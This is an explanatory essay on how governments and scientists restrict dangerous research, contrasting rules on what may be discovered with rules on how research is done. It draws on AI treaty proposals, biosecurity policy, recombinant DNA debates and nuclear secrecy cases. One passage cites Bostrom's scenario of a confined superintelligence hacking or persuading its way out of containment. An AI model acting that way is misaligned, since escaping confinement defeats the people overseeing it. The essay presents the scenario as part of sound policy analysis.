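# Restricting what AI research may discover or how it is carried out

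## Two ways to restrict dangerous research

Governments, funding bodies and scientists use two kinds of rule to restrict research they consider dangerous. A content rule restricts what people may investigate, discover, build or publish because of what the result is. A procedure rule allows researchers to study a question but governs how they do it, for example by requiring review, containment, consent or monitoring. Secrecy about the design of nuclear weapons is a content rule, while the ethics review that a medical trial must pass is a procedure rule. In 2025 and 2026, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) proposed both kinds of rule for AI research. Philosophers and lawyers have argued over content rules for much longer.

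Suppose a team of AI researchers wants to find a cheaper way to train a frontier model, meaning a model at or near the highest general capability of its time. The team thinks it can match the best existing models with a tenth of the training compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that computers carry out to train a model, and more of it requires more chips and money. Training produces the model weights, which are the numbers the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and modify the model without repeating the training.

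Under a content rule, the team may not look for such a method at all, however carefully it works. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists a rule of this sort, which would identify and ban lines of algorithmic research that are too dangerous or destabilising. Under a procedure rule, the team could go ahead if it met certain conditions, such as registering the project, running its experiments on computers that an inspector can monitor, and submitting its results for review.

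*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, provides for both. Artificial superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Article VIII covers "restricted research" on AI algorithms and hardware, and a division of the treaty body would class every restricted activity as either controlled or prohibited. States would monitor controlled research and open it to the division's review. They would not conduct prohibited research, and they would have to prevent anyone else in their territory from conducting it. Whether research on the cheaper training method was monitored or banned would therefore depend on its classification, which the treaty body could later change.

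Terms vary, even within one institute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), also from MIRI, uses "restricted research" only for prohibited research and leaves open where its boundary should lie. It mentions research on decentralised training, which spreads a model's training over scattered computers, as a less obvious candidate for a ban. Such research could undermine the inspections on which an agreement would depend, even if the resulting model was not dangerous.

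The name of a mechanism does not always show which kind of rule it enforces. Review is usually a matter of procedure, but the US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses it to enforce a ban. Agencies may not fund "dangerous gain-of-function research", which is work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways and could seriously harm society. They may fund research that only has the potential to do this, once an independent board has reviewed it, but the board's job is to make sure that the project stays outside the banned class. The researchers' risk mitigation plan has the same purpose, and the policy states that it is not a plan for allowing the dangerous work to proceed. The grounds for refusing permission show which kind of rule applies. Under a content rule they are what the team would find or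 make, and under a procedure rule they are how the team would work.

### From the question to access

Rules can apply at any stage of a project. When researchers choose their question, rules usually restrict content, as does the ban on certain lines of algorithmic research. Procedural rules at this stage mainly require researchers to make a declaration. For example, the US government's 2026 policy requires lead researchers, before they apply for federal money, to determine whether the proposed work falls into the dangerous or the potentially dangerous class and to confirm this in writing.

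Most procedure rules, such as requirements for consent forms, ethics boards or sealed laboratories, restrict how researchers may study a question without restricting which questions they may study. Sometimes, though, only an unacceptable method could answer a question, and then a procedure rule prevents researchers from finding the answer as effectively as a content rule would.

Limits on materials can be procedural or can work as content rules. The 2026 policy's safeguards include limits on physical access to laboratories and research materials, which are plainly procedural. In AI, the scarce material is computing power. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would use hardware controls to limit the compute used to create an AI system. This limit works as a content rule even though it names no forbidden topic, because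 it is meant to prevent smarter-than-human general-purpose AI from being created.

A rule can also begin to apply when a result appears. The American definition of dangerous gain-of-function research covers work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the listed outcomes, so an experiment not designed to be dangerous can meet the definition while it is under way. The researcher must then stop immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours.

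A content rule applied at publication allows the research but restricts the spread of its findings. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses a scheme modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, the American law that restricts information about nuclear weapons. Certain agencies could classify AI research, including research done outside government, and anyone who published it would face consequences similar to those for publishing other classified information. A procedural rule would instead add extra review before publication. The US government has only suggested that journal editors "could consider" stricter scrutiny of manuscripts that describe potentially dangerous work.

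The last kind of restriction is on access, which for AI largely means access to the model's weights. A government that forbids a company to release a model because of what the model can do is applying a content rule. If it allows the release provided that the company checks users' identities and logs their use, it is applying a procedure rule. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* discusses an approval scheme for AI models alongside classification. That scheme could be either kind of rule, depending on what an applicant has to show.

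### Process risk and outcome risk

When people call research dangerous, they may mean either of two kinds of harm. Process risk is the risk of harm during the research, such as a virus escaping from a laboratory or a subject being injured. Outcome risk is the risk of harm from using what the research found or made, even if the work itself was faultless.

The US government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), which the 2026 policy replaced, drew a similar distinction between biosafety and biosecurity incidents. A researcher's accidental exposure to a pathogen, or its release from containment, is a biosafety incident. Theft and the deliberate misuse of information, products or technology are biosecurity incidents. These categories closely match process and outcome risk, though theft fits badly because a thief who takes a virus from a freezer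 exploits a security failure during the research, while the harm comes afterwards from what the researchers made.

One way to tell the two risks apart is to ask whether the result would still be dangerous if the research had been carried out perfectly, with no accidents and with every subject's consent. A trial of a blood-pressure drug on patients who never agreed to take part wrongs the patients, but the finding about the drug is harmless. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is dangerous even if it comes from a careful laboratory, because someone who wants to make the pathogen can use it just as well. The cheaper training method is like the sequence. If it is dangerous for many more people to be able to build frontier models, the method is dangerous however well the team that found it behaved.

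Secure storage is a procedure too, and a result that nobody outside the laboratory ever obtains can do little damage. The test therefore applies to the result once other people have it, whether through publication, sale or independent rediscovery. A "yes" means that better laboratory practice cannot remove the danger. It does not settle whether to forbid the research, keep the finding secret, control access or accept the risk for the sake of the benefits.

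Anyone who applies the test before the work begins has to guess at the result. Under the US government's 2024 policy, an outcome was "reasonably anticipated" if people with the relevant expertise would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes they considered technically possible but highly unlikely did not count. The 2026 policy defines "has the potential" in nearly the same words. Neither policy puts a number on the likelihood, so two boards could apply the rule correctly to the same proposal and still disagree.

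### Information hazards, dual-use research and forbidden knowledge

Three terms recur in debates about outcome risk, and writers often treat them as interchangeable, which they are not.

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Among the types it describes are data hazards, which lie in specifics such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even when the details are missing. For example, a capable developer who hears that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest, and a demonstration that such a bomb works may be enough help on its own. Removing the technical details from a paper therefore addresses the data hazard but may leave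 the idea hazard in place. Concealment can even add to the risk, since an adversary who notices it may infer that the idea is valuable.

Bostrom's category is very wide, and includes even a relative giving away the score of a match that someone meant to watch later. He also declined to estimate how common or serious information hazards are, or to weigh them against the benefits of information, so calling something an information hazard is not by itself a reason to suppress it. The US government's 2026 policy nonetheless lists an information hazard among the negative effects on society that can bring research within its scope.

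Dual-use research is a narrower idea, because it concerns research alone. The US government's 2024 policy defines it as research conducted for legitimate purposes that yields knowledge, technologies or products with both benevolent and harmful uses. Because that describes a great deal of science, the policy singled out "dual use research of concern", meaning life sciences research that can reasonably be expected to provide something people could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The condition about modification separates a usable recipe from a basic discovery that is still many steps away from a weapon.

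The sociologists Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011), in *Forbidden Knowledge*, use the term for knowledge that people consider "too sensitive, dangerous, or taboo to produce". They find two main types in the literature: knowledge that researchers could obtain only by unacceptable means, and knowledge that threatens a sacred order because it would give human beings powers thought to belong to God alone. Silk (2019), in *Forbidden Knowledge in Scientific Research*, makes the same division in more secular terms, between objections to experimental methods and objections to a discovery's effect on society. His example of the second is research that looks for biological explanations of differences in mathematical ability between boys and girls. The term therefore covers the concerns of both procedure rules and content rules, and someone who calls a piece of knowledge forbidden could be objecting to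 how it is obtained or to what it would do.

Working scientists seem to distinguish between restricting what research may discover and restricting how it is carried out. In 2002 and 2003, Kempner and colleagues interviewed 41 academic researchers. Thirty-six agreed that a journal should reject a paper if its reviewers conclude that the data were collected by unethical methods, while 37 disagreed that a journal should reject a paper because its results would undermine or clash with societal norms. Opinion split on whether society has a right to limit both what scientists study and how they perform their research, with 23 in favour and 15 against. The sample is small, and the answers are little evidence of how the same people would have judged a finding that helps somebody build a weapon, which is very different from one that offends social norms.

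### Two complications in AI

In most sciences, such as virology, a rule about what "can be learned" applies only to researchers and the people who read their papers. In AI it could also apply to the model, which learns too. A government could forbid researchers to study a subject, or a developer could keep the subject out of a model's training data, and neither measure implies the other. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* includes measures aimed at researchers and at models. Besides the ban on lines of algorithmic research, it suggests that developers add a prohibition on accelerating AI research to their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. That prohibition would limit the help a model gives but leave its users free to do the same research themselves.

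The two meanings overlap once models do research. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, points out that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could automate AI research. In the earlier example, the team might fully obey a ban while a model elsewhere found the cheaper training method.

The other complication is that AI research often produces a working system along with a finding. In biology, knowing how to make something is usually separate from making it, and the US government's 2026 policy places its prohibition between the two. Purely computational work, even work that designs novel biological agents, remains permissible unless a country, institution or person of concern takes part. Once a proposal includes plans to create the agent, the policy applies. AI research has little room for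 such a prohibition. To show that a new training method works, the team has to train a model with it, and any dangerous ability the model has is already in its weights before anyone writes a paper.

Process risk and outcome risk then overlap. Bostrom describes a superintelligence that can communicate with its human gatekeepers only by text but might still hack or talk its way out of confinement. Such an escape would happen during the research, like a laboratory accident, but the harm would come from the abilities of what the researchers had made. He largely separates "artificial intelligence hazards" from information hazards because the threat comes from the program's own sophistication, and it can cause harm without anyone learning anything. He still includes them in his scheme as a form of "development hazard", the risk that progress in a field gives people capabilities with bad consequences.

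The test of the faultless procedure is harder to apply to AI. A virologist's gloves and airlocks do not change the virus, but the way a developer trains a model largely determines how the model behaves. Faultless training might therefore produce a different, safer model, and a rule that appears to restrict only procedure may in practice determine which models are created. For AI, the test has to be whether a model with the same capabilities would still be dangerous in the hands of anyone who obtained the weights, even if its training and testing had been faultless.

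## The argument over forbidden knowledge

The modern argument over whether any knowledge should be off limits took shape in the United States in the 1970s, after biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. The technique, known as recombinant DNA, worried some of the scientists who used it, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. Most of the public dispute was about a process risk, that bacteria might escape from a laboratory. A few writers went further and asked whether some results would do harm even if nothing escaped.

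### The case for limits

The molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer, in *An Inquiry Into Inquiry* (1976), separated limits on the means of research from limits on its ends. He thought limits on means rested on widely accepted ethical principles, though people might disagree about how to apply them. Under these principles, researchers should not experiment on people against their will or expose the public to hazards it has not accepted. He considered cost an intermediate case, because a government that refuses to spend 100 billion dollars on landing a man on Mars has judged that the knowledge is not worth the price.

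Sinsheimer then named four lines of research whose results he expected to do more harm than good in the society of his time. Contact with a more advanced extraterrestrial civilisation could crush human self-respect, and science in particular, once people realised that someone already knew the answers. Cheaper ways to separate isotopes for nuclear fuel and weapons would make power slightly cheaper and bombs far easier to make. A simple method of choosing a child's sex could unbalance the population. Finally, he doubted that keeping people young for as long as possible, which a congressional committee had called a "great goal", was desirable.

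Sinsheimer offered these examples for discussion and allowed that they might be "personal crotchets". They reflected a general idea about the order in which discoveries arrive. He wanted some proportion between the power to predict a harm and the power to avert it, and asked what use it was to predict a genetic disease that nobody could treat. In *The Presumptions of Science* (1978) he preferred the word "inopportune" to "forbidden", and compared human knowledge to the information in an embryo's genome, which must emerge in an orderly sequence for the organism to survive. Inopportune knowledge may become acceptable later, so the restraint he proposed could be a delay.

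Of the four examples, only isotope separation is a clear case of outcome risk. The other three rest on guesses about morale, parents' choices and what makes a life good, and reasonable people disagree about all of these.

The usual defence of free inquiry is that research is a form of thought, and that the state should not restrict thought because it harms nobody. In *Freedom of Scientific Inquiry and the Public Interest* (1976), the philosopher Hans Jonas replied that a modern experimenter has to act on the world to learn about it, and that society may restrain actions even when their purpose is knowledge. This is a good argument for restricting how research is carried out. It is a weaker argument for restricting what research may discover, since it gives no reason to forbid a dangerous result that somebody could reach by harmless means, such as calculation.

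In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Philip Kitcher argued for restraint in research into whether a disadvantaged group is naturally inferior in some respect, such as intelligence. He reasoned that people who are already prejudiced against the group need much less evidence to keep believing a stereotype than to give it up. Findings that seem to support the stereotype therefore make the group's position worse, while findings against it help little. Kitcher concluded that researchers cannot justify such work simply by appealing to a right of free inquiry. He nevertheless opposed banning it, because a ban would look like an attempt to hide an uncomfortable truth and would let the researchers present themselves as new Galileos.

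In Kitcher's cases, the harm comes from what people believe, without anyone having to build anything. His argument therefore does not extend to weapons, which are dangerous whatever people believe.

### The case for openness

Hardly anyone on the other side claimed that scientists may do whatever they like. In *The Recombinant DNA Debate*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (1978) noted that opponents of the research raised the principle of unqualified freedom more often than the research's defenders did, apparently to refute it. He agreed that the principle was indefensible, because it would allow a researcher to study professors' married lives in their bedrooms without their consent, or to test the effects of plutonium on small children. Stich concluded that free inquiry is a qualified right. Both counterexamples involve intolerable methods, so they support procedure rules but leave open whether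 a content rule is ever justified.

Some of the fiercest critics of recombinant DNA research also did not seek to restrict what it could discover. In a statement printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), the Boston branch of the activist group Science for the People accepted the right to ask questions and seek answers, and denied "only the right to create hazards in the process". The group wanted to delay the work and then confine it to a few isolated laboratories.

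Stich was equally critical of what he called the "doomsday scenario" argument for a total ban. Its supporters pointed out that even a low-risk experiment might conceivably produce a killer bacterium, and that no benefit could justify the destruction of society. Their case for a ban depended on the principle that people should never do anything that could possibly end in catastrophe. That principle would forbid nearly all scientific research, since any new chemical might turn out to be an uncontainable carcinogen. It would also count against a ban, because without the research people might one day be unable to adapt their crops to a changed climate and might starve.

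He took a more moderate principle seriously. It would stop an activity unless people knew with considerable assurance that disaster was very unlikely, though it still ignored the benefits. To show how scientists might reach such assurance, Stich broke an accidental epidemic into four events. Researchers would have to make a pathogenic bacterium, it would have to escape, the strain would have to be able to live in nature, and it would have to compete with microbes already there. If each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened, then

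P(epidemic) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ ≤ p₂ × p₃.

Experiments can help to estimate p₂ and p₃, the chances of escape and survival, and their product sets an upper limit on the risk. If the chance of escape were 1 in 1,000 and the chance of survival 1 in 100, the risk could not exceed 1 in 100,000. For the other two events, Stich would use the highest estimate that a responsible scientist would give. If the benefits outweighed even this worst case, the research could go ahead.

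The method works much better for accidents than for misuse. Someone who wanted to cause an epidemic would carry the organism out of the laboratory, or recreate it from the published description, and choose a strain that could survive. The barriers that keep Stich's estimate low would offer little protection. The risk would depend mostly on whether anyone had both the skill and the intention, which no laboratory experiment can measure.

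Another philosopher, Carl Cohen, considered the possible grounds for a ban in *When May Research Be Stopped?* (1977). Some concerned the product of research and others its process, and he argued that none justified stopping recombinant DNA work. In *Limiting science* (1978), the biologist David Baltimore argued that society should set the pace of basic research and scientists should choose its direction. Sinsheimer also wanted to control the pace, but for particular lines of work, and a government that slows one line while funding others in effect chooses a direction. The two biologists therefore disagreed mainly about whether outsiders may single out a subject to slow down.

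### How well the arguments for openness hold up

Baltimore's side could point out that nobody knows where basic research will lead. The discovery of insulin grew out of experiments on the pancreas in 1889 that were meant to study digestion. Work on bacterial enzymes in the 1960s unexpectedly gave biologists the tools to cut and join DNA. Sinsheimer's example of sex selection also supports the point. The imbalance he feared did appear in parts of Asia, but largely because parents used ultrasound scans and abortion, which a ban on research into predetermining sex would not have prevented.

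Unexpected discoveries can also be harmful. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had unintentionally made a mousepox virus that could overcome vaccination. In a 2022 article in *New Humanist*, the philosopher Heather Douglas doubts that lucky discoveries justify the research that led to them. Early chemotherapy drugs came out of work on mustard gas, but she does not think medicine needed chemical weapons to find them. Unpredictability is also a weaker defence when a project has a definite aim. A team looking for a cheaper way to separate isotopes, or to train a frontier model, knows roughly what it will have if it succeeds.

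Defenders of research also say that if one team holds back, another will make the discovery anyway. Sinsheimer denied that science follows a fixed path, because what scientists discover depends partly on what they are inspired to look for. Even a temporary delay may be valuable if people use the time to prepare. The argument also weakens the case for doing the work, since the world loses little if one team forgoes a discovery that others are about to make. How easily another team could do the work depends on what the research requires. Early nuclear weapons research needed large, conspicuous facilities, but scientists can do much of modern biology with modest equipment in almost any country.

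A third defence holds that knowledge is neutral and that responsibility for harm lies with those who use it. Sinsheimer called this "very largely a cop-out", arguing that a market society quickly adopts anything that promises pleasure, profit or military strength, and lacks the means and the will to stop itself. The philosopher David Koepsell asks what entitles scientists to disclaim responsibility when they are best placed to reveal new and deadly aspects of nature. The defence is still reasonable when society can control the step from knowledge to use. Governments can regulate dynamite without suppressing chemistry, because a bomber has to obtain explosives. They have much less chance of controlling use without suppressing knowledge when the finding is nearly all a user needs.

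The last of these defences, that suppression hinders protection as well as attack, is the hardest to answer in general. Research on a pathogen may be the only route to a vaccine, and Stich's point about the dangers of doing nothing applies here too. Both choices might end in disaster, but the two disasters are not necessarily equally likely. A board considering a particular experiment can ask whether this finding is necessary for protection or safer work would be enough, and whether the protection or the attack would arrive first. If an attacker could use a result within months and a vaccine would take years, Sinsheimer's concern about the order of discoveries gives a reason to wait.

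### Speech and conduct in American law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, but courts test some restrictions more strictly than others. When a law restricts speech because of its subject or message, courts presume the law invalid unless the government can show that it is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. They are more suspicious of such laws because a government could use them to silence its critics. Neutral rules about the time, place or manner of speech face an easier test, as do laws about conduct that burden speech only incidentally. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card in protest, because the government's interest in preserving the cards was unrelated to suppressing his views.

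Publishing a paper is speech, but growing a virus is conduct, so a state may require sealed laboratories even if this makes some experiments impossible. A law that forbids an experiment because of what people would learn from it is a harder case, because it regulates conduct in order to restrict information. Defenders of research argue that freedom to exchange ideas means little without freedom to produce them. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court compared the work of the press with that of academic researchers, among others, but refused to excuse reporters from testifying before grand juries. The Court has not settled how far the First Amendment protects experiments.

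The legal distinction therefore does not quite match the one between content rules and procedure rules. A ban on making a lethal pathogen is a content rule, but a court could treat it as an ordinary restriction on conduct if the government was concerned about the organism itself. A ban on publishing the pathogen's genetic sequence would face a much stronger constitutional objection. Two well-known court cases tested how far the government may restrict technical publications, one over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb and the other over the source code of an encryption program.

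The government has more freedom to set restrictions when it is paying. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed it to fund family planning projects on condition that they did not counsel abortion. For that reason, a funding rule such as the 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function research is probably easier to defend than a ban that applies to everyone, but it does not restrict privately funded work.

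### The trouble with legal bans

Even a ban that survives in court is hard to enforce, because researchers can move. Some American stem cell scientists left for countries with more welcoming laws, and a country that bans research on a subject still faces any risks from work done elsewhere. International agreement is difficult even when governments largely share an aim. Every country on record at the United Nations supported a declaration against cloning human beings, but the effort to ban it faltered over whether to include cloning embryos for medical research.

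Legislators also struggle to define what they want to forbid. After the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1996, members of at least 26 state legislatures introduced bills against human cloning, using at least 14 different definitions. Bills in five states did not cover the technique used to make Dolly and could have made it a crime to produce identical twins. A vague law can also stop research it does not mention. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". The agency read this as a ban on research into gun violence, and Congress did not clarify the law until 2018. Douglas cites this case in *New Humanist* as an example of a "mushy" restriction. She accepts that bans are sometimes right, but wants them to be precise, widely known and open to challenge.

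The third problem is that research is unpredictable, so a ban may block useful discoveries or miss dangerous ones. The fourth is that laws change slowly. The Delaney Clause, passed in 1958 when carcinogens seemed rare, prohibited food additives found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists soon found that many substances cause some cancer in animals at very high doses, but courts would not let regulators ignore trivial risks, and Congress waited until 1996 to exempt pesticide residues. The fifth problem is politics. In 2003 some members of Congress attacked a list of federally funded studies of human sexuality, which was later found to have been compiled by a conservative advocacy group.

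Most of these problems can affect rules about procedure too. A law on consent may be badly written or out of date, and researchers can escape it by going abroad. A mistaken ban is harder to notice, though, because nobody can point to the discovery it prevented.

Partly for these reasons, some legal scholars would reserve narrow bans for extreme cases. For dual-use work, they would rather control harmful applications or restrict publication. In 2007 a US biosecurity advisory board described a range of options, including adding context to a paper, deleting sensitive details, limiting its circulation, and not publishing it. These measures work better if journals adopt them voluntarily, since a law imposing them would face First Amendment challenges. They also don't address objections to the research itself, such as objections to destroying human embryos. There, the same scholars rely more on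 professional norms and codes of conduct, which scientists can revise quickly and which still affect a researcher's reputation after a move abroad. Francis Fukuyama, in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), thought this too weak for an industry with money at stake, and called for institutions with the power to enforce rules.

### How researchers are constrained in practice

Professional norms already restrain science more than formal rules do, according to Kempner, Perlis and Merz (2005). Their paper in *Science* reported the first findings from a set of interviews that Kempner and colleagues used again in 2011. They had planned a survey, but ten pilot interviews showed that researchers could seldom recall deciding against a project and had little insight into what they did not study, so the team switched to conversations of 30 to 45 minutes. It approached 95 people at highly ranked American departments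 and among holders of federal grants for addiction research, reached 76 and interviewed 41. The interviewees included ten sociologists, nine microbiologists and nine researchers on drugs and alcohol, but only one computer scientist.

Nearly half of the researchers felt constrained by formal controls such as government regulations and university guidelines, and they generally agreed that these gave important protection. But they felt most affected by informal constraints. Forty-two per cent said their own work had been a target for censure. Some discovered that they had broken an unspoken rule only when activists, journalists or colleagues attacked them after publication. Others avoided trouble, for example by studying mice or yeast instead of dogs because they feared animal rights groups.

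The researchers chose fields because their subjects were controversial, and they warned that their figures do not describe scientists in general. They also relied on what people remembered and were willing to admit. Still, the interviews suggest a problem with replacing laws with norms. A regulation is written down, so its opponents can see what it prevents and campaign to change it. An informal norm leaves little record, and it may protect a researcher's comfort instead of the public. Norms are also not always enough to prevent serious danger. One respondent said that "every microbiologist knows not to make a more virulent pathogen", but the US government later decided it needed rules against funding such work.

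### Who decides

Even without a ban, scientists, funders and activists influence what people discover. The bioethicist Marc Lappé made this point to a U.S. House of Representatives subcommittee in September 1977, saying that political and social forces affect which problems researchers choose, how they test them and how people use early results. In the 1970s, for example, public health programmes screened black Americans for the sickle cell trait without adequately educating the public, and many people came to think of carriers as ill or somehow to blame. Lappé was convinced that basic research flourishes only when it is unregulated, but he wanted people it might harm to have some recourse.

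If Lappé was right about these influences, the usual question about forbidden knowledge is too narrow. Every grant favours one subject over others, and those who award grants know as little about the eventual results as those who would forbid the work. People who ask the usual question assume that research is a neutral search for truth that society either leaves alone or interrupts, and that those imposing a ban would know what they were giving up. Whether to ban a particular line of research is then part of a larger question about who chooses the directions of science, and how.

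The two sides of the recombinant DNA dispute disagreed about whether the public should have a say over the research. *Who Decides Who Decides?* (1977) described a common belief among university teachers that people outside a field should not arbitrarily constrain inquiry in it, and warned that giving citizens a say could set a precedent. Science for the People wanted every citizen to have a vote on whether the research should continue, and wanted technicians, custodians and dishwashers on laboratory safety committees. The case for public control is strong when the public bears the risk, but voters and their representatives may still judge that risk badly. Sinsheimer, who wanted more restraint, thought that anyone given such power would probably abuse it.

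## State secrecy for nuclear weapon design and cryptography

No American content rule is stricter than the one on nuclear weapon design. It applies even to people who have never worked for the government and to ideas they worked out themselves. The government has also tried, with much less success, to control research on cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers, mainly through export law. Since 2025 it has applied export law to AI models as well.

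### The physicists' voluntary silence

Physicists restricted nuclear knowledge before any government did. In early 1939, soon after nuclear fission was discovered, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began asking colleagues in America to keep their results from Germany. Scientists had always held back unfinished work to avoid giving rivals hints, as Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret* explains, but Szilard wanted them to withhold finished results because of what a hostile state might do with them. In March he and Edward Teller made this case to Enrico Fermi, who thought the group should publish but agreed to go along with the majority. Within days they learned that Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had already published similar work.

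The group then sought a wider agreement with Niels Bohr's help. Henry Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, that leading American and British physicists agreed to stop publishing. Joliot refused, apparently because the *Physical Review* had printed an American letter sent in before everyone had joined the agreement. Papers continued to appear freely for about another year. In April 1940 Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication in American scientific journals, and self-censorship then became fairly complete.

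By that time Fermi's group had measured how well graphite would work in a reactor, and a senior colleague persuaded Fermi not to publish the figure. A German physicist later got a discouraging result for graphite and his colleagues gave up on it, so the American silence may have kept Germany from finding a cheap way to build a reactor. But stopping publication can also reveal secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

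Voluntary secrecy only worked if everyone who could do the work agreed to it. In 1939 a single laboratory's refusal defeated it. It worked better in 1940, when an American committee could reach most of the authors whose papers mattered.

### Secret from the moment it exists

When the war ended, scientists expected to publish again. APS News (2024) reports that in early 1946 John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, prepared to print papers that their authors had withheld. The physicist Edward Condon agreed that more delay would only hold up research, but because of the "spy scare hysteria" he advised Tate to consult the former chairman of the Manhattan Project's declassification committee. Tate did so, although he believed Smyth's report had already indicated everything in the papers.

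Smyth's report was meant to show scientists what they could safely discuss, and it left out sensitive subjects such as most of the chemistry of plutonium. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts how a group of physicists in Pennsylvania started from the report, worked out as much of the missing material as they could in seminars, and by early 1946 had compiled their notes into a book for publication. An ordinary secrecy rule could not have stopped them, because it binds only people who have been given a secret, and nobody had leaked anything to them.

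The government was considering two different ways of controlling the bomb. A State Department report in March 1946 proposed international control of the materials needed to make one. Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013), by the historian Alex Wellerstein, stresses that this plan relied on physical control of materials and explicitly not on secrecy. Meanwhile, Congress was drafting a bill on domestic atomic energy. An early draft called for the release of technical information "with the utmost liberality", subject to foreign and domestic policy. According to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress had replaced that section with one headed "Control of Information" by the time President Truman received the bill in August.

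The new section created a category called restricted data, which covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to produce power, except data that the new Atomic Energy Commission had released. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* describes the Act as continuing the Manhattan Project's rigid controls under a civilian commission. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened nuclear power to private companies, kept the category.

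Restricted data is secret until an official decides otherwise, whereas most government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. Lawyers call restricted data "born secret". Under the statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, the commission must declassify data that can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". Wellerstein, quoted in Cliffipedia's *Born secret*, notes that officials came to read the words "all data" very literally, so that they covered information discovered by anyone, inside or outside government.

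The Act makes it a crime to communicate restricted data with reason to believe that doing so will injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign country, and it lets the government ask a court to stop someone who is about to do so. Although the Act does not ban thinking about weapon design, it comes close to banning the research for private physicists, who have little reason to pursue discoveries they may not share with anyone.

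### United States v. Progressive

The government tested this power against the press in 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used unclassified sources, and the magazine said it wanted to inform public debate about nuclear policy. Officials offered to rewrite the article without the restricted data. *The H-Bomb Case* records that the magazine refused, and on 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred it from publishing the article.

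Such an order is a prior restraint, which stops publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, and American courts almost never allow one. Experts on both sides agreed that Morland's account was accurate but disagreed about whether it could do harm. According to EBSCO's summary of the testimony, government witnesses said it could help other countries build a fusion bomb, while defence witnesses said scientists already knew the information and anyone could find it in public sources.

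Judge Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country to move faster. He saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. He thought the government had satisfied both the Atomic Energy Act and the test of grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm that two Supreme Court justices had proposed in the Pentagon Papers case. His main reason was that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe First Amendment rights, whereas a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

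This reasoning is based on the worst outcome and leaves out how likely it is, as did the case for banning recombinant DNA research that Stich had criticised. An injunction against one magazine would certainly restrict the magazine, but it would hardly reduce the chance of annihilation if other people could assemble the same information from public sources.

Events soon supported the defence on that point. In a talk that MPR (1979) recorded in June, the magazine's editor said that Joe Manning, a reporter for the *Milwaukee Sentinel*, had spent a week in public libraries and published his own article on thermonuclear weapons without contacting *The Progressive*. The magazine submitted Manning's article as evidence in its appeal. The court order forbade the editor to say whether the article was accurate.

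In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped its case. *The Progressive* had been under restraint for more than six months by then, and it ran Morland's article in November. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* also attributes the government's decision partly to publication by other newspapers. Because the government withdrew, no appeals court ruled on the injunction, and it remains unsettled whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional when applied to private citizens.

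The lawsuit may have done more harm than the article, because to win the injunction the government had to tell the court that a freelance writer had correctly guessed how the bomb worked. Readers could not have known whether he was right before the government sued.

### The Nth Country Experiment

The government already had evidence of how much an outsider could learn about bomb design. In spring 1964, before China's first nuclear test, the Livermore laboratory in California began a secret study of whether a new country could design a bomb without access to secrets. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory hired three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had little or no experience of nuclear physics. They could use only unclassified information. The project ran until April 1967.

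The Nth Country Experiment concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" nuclear weapon. The physicists later told journalists that their design, if built and tested, would have had about the explosive force of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003). The Energy Department released a heavily censored version of the final report in 1995. It omitted even the list of unclassified publications the physicists had read, presumably because the list would save others the effort of searching.

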